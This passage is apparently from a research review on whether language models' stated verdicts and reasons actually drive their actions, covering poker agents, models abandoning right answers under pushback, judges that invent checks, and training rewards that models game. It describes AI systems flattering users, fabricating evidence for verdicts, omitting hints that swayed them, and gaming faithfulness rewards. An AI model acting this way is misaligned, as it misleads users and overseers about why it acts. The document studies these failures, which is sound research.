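No study published by December 2026 appears to report these rates for authors that judge outside critiques, though some come close. Bui's coding agents often edited their files without explicitly agreeing with the complaint. On one benchmark, Gemini 3.6 Flash did so after 7 of 11 mistaken complaints. But these agents didn't have to state a verdict, so their edits didn't contradict anything they had written.

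Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the opposite mismatch a "superficial fix" in their annotation guidelines. The reply might announce that the tone is now more formal when the text hasn't changed. A program can find revisions that repeat the old answer, as *Seq@K* points out, but finding revisions that change the wrong thing requires a person. In one case from *Seq@K*, the feedback was that a refusal had to be explicitly based on the user's gender, but each new attempt reworded the refusal and still based it on the user's netball team.

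Some mismatches between the verdict and the edit are reasonable. An author may notice and add the missing odd case while checking the mistaken charge that the proof about n² + n is circular. An author may also accept a critique but postpone the fix, as some developers did in the study by Cynthia and colleagues. Comparing the edit with the action recorded in the verdict is therefore better than comparing it with the label alone. An unchanged file is then consistent with "valid, fix postponed", as is a changed proof with "invalid, but adding the odd case".

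### Poker players that do what they say

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured how often language models' actions matched their stated decisions in simulated games of Texas Hold'em poker. The players were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner. They reasoned about a hand, wrote their decision (fold, check, call or raise) on a separate line, and then gave the action in a format that the program could execute. The stated decision and the action differed in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.4% for DeepSeek and 1.8% for Flash-Lite.

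Wang also tried to recover the decision from the reasoning, using a program that searched for phrases like "should raise". The apparent mismatch rose to 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. Most of that was measurement error, because a player often mentions several options before choosing one and the program took the last phrase it recognised. The program also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses. An author that weighs both sides of a critique in prose would cause the same problem, so anyone measuring mismatches needs a label in a fixed place.

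### Right reasoning, wrong answer

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* found far more disagreement when a user pushed back. Qwen3-32B answered multiple-choice questions and then faced eight challenges in a row that contained no evidence, such as "Are you sure?" or the claim that some wrong option was clearly the answer. When the model first abandoned a right answer, the researchers had a language model read Qwen3-32B's written reasoning to identify which option the reasoning had settled on.

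In about half of these cases, the reasoning still supported the right answer. One question asked where tonsillar tissue is found. After a single "Are you sure?", the model again concluded in its reasoning that the answer was option C, but then told the user that it was D.

The researchers repeated the test with the model's separate thinking stage switched off. The last column of this table multiplies the two before it:

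| Questions | Thinking | Right answers abandoned | Reasoning still right at that point | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 12.0% | 50.7% | 6.1% |
| | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (up to ten options) | On | 17.5% | 50.0% | 8.8% |
| | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% | 5.4% |

Thinking made the model much less likely to give in. When it did give in, though, its answer often contradicted its own reasoning.

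Measurement error, like that in the poker study, probably doesn't explain most of these contradictions. When GPT-4o reread the reasoning in 100 of the contradictory cases, it extracted the same option in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13, and extracted a different option in one. So some of the reasoning was equivocal, but the judge had seldom misread it.

The contradiction seems to arise after the reasoning ends. The researchers stopped the model at that point and checked which option it would most probably give if it had to answer immediately. In 84% of the contradictory cases, this was the correct option, but the model gave a different one in its full reply. The errors were concentrated in rounds where the user had named a specific wrong option.

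### Why the two results differ

Wang's percentages are shares of all decisions, while the figure of about half is a share of only the cases in which the model had already given in. As a share of the questions that Qwen3-32B first answered correctly, the contradictions come to 6% to 9% over eight rounds of pressure, which is still several times the rate in the poker games.

Pressure is the most obvious remaining difference. Nobody told the poker agents to reconsider a decision, whereas Qwen3-32B had the user's objections in its context when it wrote its reply. An author that has just rejected a critique is in the same position as Qwen3-32B if the critique is still in its prompt.

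However, pressure may not be necessary. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They examined three moves in which the agent walked into a wall. Each time, the model correctly reported that the way was blocked when they asked it separately about the same position. Three cases are very few, and the model may not have considered the wall when it chose the move, even if it could report the wall when asked.

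Whether the final decision follows the verdict also depends on the task. On school arithmetic problems, the reasoning was still right in only 32% of first capitulations (25 cases), probably because the answer is the last line of the calculation. A poker action is similarly close to the stated decision, since the agent only has to repeat one word. A revision can run to hundreds of lines, which gives an author many more opportunities to depart from its verdict.

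The format may explain the most. Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b both reason in a separate channel before replying, and gpt-oss-20b's reasoning was still right in 9 of 17 first capitulations on MMLU-Pro. Gemma 4 31B, which the researchers had reason within the reply, was closer to Qwen3-32B with thinking off, at 19% to 22%, though this rests on only 30 cases. DeepSeek-Reasoner also uses a separate channel, but Wang read its decision from a line in the reply. If its answer had departed from its private reasoning before that line, the decision and the action would still have agreed. An author could likewise reach one conclusion in private, write the opposite verdict and then follow that verdict.

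*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* reports that forcing the answer to match the reasoning did more harm than good. Whenever the two disagreed, the model had to write a new reply based on the option its reasoning had reached. On the general knowledge questions, 56% of these interventions made the answer worse and 13% corrected it, and final accuracy fell by 2.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, 35% made the answer worse and 19% corrected it, and final accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

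The researchers attribute the harm to reasoning written under pressure, which mentions both the user's wrong option and the right one, so that the new reply often adopts the wrong one. Some of the harm may also have come from cases where the reasoning was wrong and the answer right, since a program that only detects disagreement between the two can't determine which is correct. Asking a model to rewrite its work until it matches its verdict would carry both risks. Restoring the old version after an "invalid" label avoids the first, because the model writes nothing new.

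### Labels that don't follow from the reasons

Wang's poker agents were less reliable one step earlier. In a separate run, each agent had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in (the amount to call as a share of the resulting pot), a rule and its decision. The rule was to fold if the chance was below the price, raise if it exceeded the price by more than 0.05, and otherwise call.

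In one hand, Haiku put its chance at 0.42 and the price at 0.167. It restated the rule correctly, and the rule required a raise because 0.42 is far above 0.217. Haiku instead decided to call, explaining that its hand had only "marginal strength". It then called, so comparing its decision with its action would have counted this hand as a success.

Wang counted a decision as an error if it differed from the one the rule gives with accurately calculated chances, and could classify 653 of Haiku's errors. Haiku had misjudged its chances in 37.8% of them, and 28.8% were close calls. In the remaining 33.4%, its numbers were plausible and its rule was correct, but its decision didn't follow from them. Such failures made up only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors, so this weakness depends heavily on the model.

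All but one of Haiku's 218 misapplications were too cautious. That looks like a strong bias, but if the rule called for a raise in most hands, most possible mistakes would have been cautious anyway. The rule is crude, and some of the overrides may have been good poker, but they were still unfaithful because the agent presented its decision as an application of the rule. In a side-by-side comparison, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

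An author could hedge in the same way, by establishing that refunded orders never reach the shop function and then labelling the complaint valid "to be safe". Wrongly accepting a complaint and wrongly rejecting one do different harm, so a study should count the two errors separately.

Some contradictions are plain enough for a program to find. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a model that rejected a code change on the grounds that tests had failed, yet cited a test record showing that they had passed. The model had confused the record with the original bug report, which described the failure before the change. This kind of mistake accounted for 10 of 61 wrongful rejections by the smallest reviewer, an eight-billion-parameter model, and for none of those by two larger reviewers.

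### Judges that stop checking

A label can follow perfectly from reasons that the model has borrowed or made up. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied how judges reach their verdicts. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Claude Opus read samples of the judges' responses and sorted their reasoning into four types:

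- In *verification*, the judge does its own work, such as tracing the code or building a counterexample.
- In a *shortcut*, it repeats what a participant said as though that were a check.
- In *frame inheritance*, it tests the solution against the solver's own account of the task instead of against the task.
- In *rationalisation*, it constructs an argument for a wrong verdict.

The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking. The ranges cover different versions of each format.

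| Judge | Task | Without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Code | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | 61–67% | 25–53% |

gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B seem to have relied on the critique instead of checking for themselves. Adding a critic also did not improve their scores, though it improved those of the other three judges.

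The wrong verdicts had different causes. When gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B approved faulty code, they took a shortcut in 92% to 100% of their responses. On the logic puzzles, the judges inherited the solver's frame in 89% to 100% of wrongful approvals. Rationalisation appeared in 67% to 100% of wrongful rejections, where the judges had done some work but it supported the wrong conclusion.

One of gpt-oss-20b's verdicts relied on a convincing but invented check. The critic had correctly pointed out that a program fails when its input is zero. The judge replied with a table of test cases in which a special rule for zero produced the right output, but the program contained no such rule. The judge gave its confidence as 0.99. Its approval followed logically from the table, so the error could be found only by comparing the table with the code. Meta-verification would need to cover this kind of evidence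 too.

These judges were assessing other models' work, and no human checked Claude Opus's classifications. Elasky and colleagues rely more on the large contrasts between judges than on the exact percentages. The categories also don't settle whether a verdict is faithful. When a judge writes "the critic seems right", that may be the real reason for its verdict, although a poor one. An argument that looks like a rationalisation may be a genuine mistake that led to the verdict.

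### Testing a verdict by changing it

Low mismatch rates don't prove that a verdict determines anything. An author could decide silently as soon as it reads a critique, write a label to match and then act on the original decision. Its labels and actions would always agree, but the label would have had no influence. To find out, a researcher has to change the verdict and let the author continue:

effect of the verdict = P(edit | label set to "valid") − P(edit | label set to "invalid")

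This effect is close to 1 if the label controls the edit. It is zero for the author that decided silently, even though both of that author's mismatch rates are also zero.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) provides a template for the swap. It replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one, reruns the agent from there and compares the final answers. For the page loader, a set of tests could look like this:

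| Change to the verdict | Expected result if the verdict is faithful |
|---|---|
| Replace "invalid" with "valid" | The author edits the page loader |
| Replace the evidence with "the server always sets hasNext to true" and ask for a new label | The label becomes "valid" |
| Delete the reasons and ask for a new label | The author becomes less sure of "invalid" |
| Reword the reasons without changing their meaning | Nothing changes |

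Swapping only the label leaves reasons that contradict it, so it is worth repeating the test with both replaced.

The evidence test specifies an expected label because any disturbance might make a model change its answer. For the same reason, *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses edits with a known target and counts only answers that change to that target. The rewording in the last row is a placebo. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) similarly pairs each real edit with one that preserves the meaning. It also scores every response, including those that were originally wrong, whereas many studies keep only the correct ones. Keeping only correct verdicts would exclude the wrong labels that authors may have rationalised.

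Okcu and colleagues ran two tests of this kind on their grid agent. In 396 trials, they gave the model one position together with part of its reasoning about another position, where it had chosen a different move. When the model had to choose immediately, it gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move it had chosen in the other position, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had chosen in the actual position.

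They also inserted a sentence stating that the model's second-choice move was correct. The model switched to that move every time when it had assigned its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6% of cases. This is encouraging for verdicts because it shows that written text can steer an action. But a sentence that calls a move correct is almost an instruction, so the result doesn't show that the model's own arguments had determined its choices.

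Okcu and colleagues forced a model to choose at many points in its reasoning and found that its preferred move typically settled about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the model clearly announced its choice, the preference had almost always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens. The early reasoning still seemed to matter, as the preference changed six times on average before it settled. But an author's final written reasons may come after the decision, even when they appear before the label.

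An unchanged label is also ambiguous. If a researcher plants the false claim that the server always sets the flag to true, a good author may reread the server's code, notice the mistake and correctly keep its label, but it would look as if the evidence didn't matter. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that models often recovered from disturbed reasoning by writing more, with random text adding over 50% to the length in many cases. Recording whether the author rereads the code would therefore be useful. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead deletes everything after the corrupted step.

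Even paraphrasing the reasoning, which is meant as a control, shortened what most models wrote next by about 60%, apparently because the new wording expressed less doubt. At least models seldom seem to notice such edits. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that recent models detected them with only very modest accuracy, and were about as good with other models' reasoning as with their own.

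Researchers with access to a model's internals can change its internal activity instead of its text. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaces the activity at the reasoning tokens with activity from a run without reasoning, then measures how much less likely the answer becomes. It does the same at randomly chosen tokens for comparison. However, a failed internal edit proves little. Okcu and colleagues could predict how decided the model was from the activity late in its reasoning, but shifting that activity towards a particular move worked only 3.6% of the time, no better than a random shift.

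### What a gate can enforce

A hard gate blocks edits in response to any critique labelled "invalid", so the rejected-but-changed rate is zero regardless of what the model does. The opposite mismatch, accepting a critique without acting on it, is harder to prevent because a program can't easily tell a real attempt at a fix from a superficial edit.

None of this affects whether the label follows from the reasons. The gate would enforce the approval based on the invented rule for zero as strictly as one based on a real test. It could even shift a mismatch to the link between reasons and label, which neither mismatch rate measures. An author inclined to edit after every complaint can't edit after writing "invalid", but it can write "valid" and make the same edit, and both rates would then look perfect.

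For simple rules, the program could do the last step of the reasoning. The author would answer whether the fault exists and whether it matters to the task, and the program would set the label to "valid" only if both answers were yes. That would prevent the kind of error Haiku made when it called instead of raising. The author could still answer either question wrongly, or choose its answers to get the label it wants.

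### The danger of rewarding agreement

Training could target the mismatches directly by giving the author a reward whenever its verdict and its action agree. Suppose an author receives 100 invalid critiques. It correctly rejects 80 and accepts 20, but edits its work after 60, including 40 of those it rejected. There are two ways to remove the 40 mismatches:

| | Critiques labelled invalid | Edits | Mismatches |
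|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| The author stops making the 40 edits | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| The author relabels the 40 critiques as valid | 40 | 60 | 0 |

Both solutions earn the full reward, but changing one word is probably easier to learn than giving up a habit of editing. If the author learned the easier solution, it would write its verdicts to fit decisions it had already made. It would lose half of its correct labels and make as many needless edits as before. Rewarding correct labels as well would rule out this solution, but the author could still make up its reasons.

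A more ambitious approach is to reward reasoning for its measured influence on the answer. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rewards by training the small model Gemma 3 4B on logic and number puzzles. Each reward applied only when the final answer was right, and some had bad side effects.

Two of the rewards were given when removing part of the reasoning changed the model's answer or made it less likely. The model learned to write about 320 to 350 tokens of mostly empty reasoning, compared with 1,890 when only right answers were rewarded. Only 27% to 30% of its responses explicitly derived the answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that an answer with so little reasoning behind it is close to a guess, which is likely to change whatever part is removed. Another reward was given when inserted errors altered the answer. This discouraged the model from catching mistakes,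 and the share of responses in which it corrected itself fell from 18% to 12%. An author trained this way might stop rereading the code when its evidence looks wrong.

Yu and colleagues' own reward shuffles the steps of the reasoning without changing their content:

score = log-probability of the answer after the original reasoning − average log-probability after shuffled versions

This avoided the empty reasoning and raised accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles to 46.8%, from 41.8% when only right answers were rewarded. When a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer, it acknowledged the hint 34.0% of the time, up from 20.2% before training. It left out the hint the rest of the time, and an author might similarly change its label because the reviewer claims to be an expert, then cite the code as its reason.

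The same training made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy measure rose from 0.106 to 0.218, the highest of the versions tested, and it declined unanswerable questions less often. Yu and colleagues think this may be an inherent drawback. An answer that depends more on the reasoning also depends more on whatever enters the reasoning, including a user's wrong suggestion. If an author's label closely follows its reasons, a false claim it copies from a critique into those reasons is more likely to affect the revision.

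Shuffling would also be hard to apply to most verdicts. Yu and colleagues exclude reasoning with fewer than four steps, and the verdict on the page loader had only two sentences. Swapping labels and evidence works at any length. Those swaps are probably safer for evaluating a trained author than as part of its reward, because with both the deletion and inserted-error rewards, the model learned to pass the test without reasoning any better.
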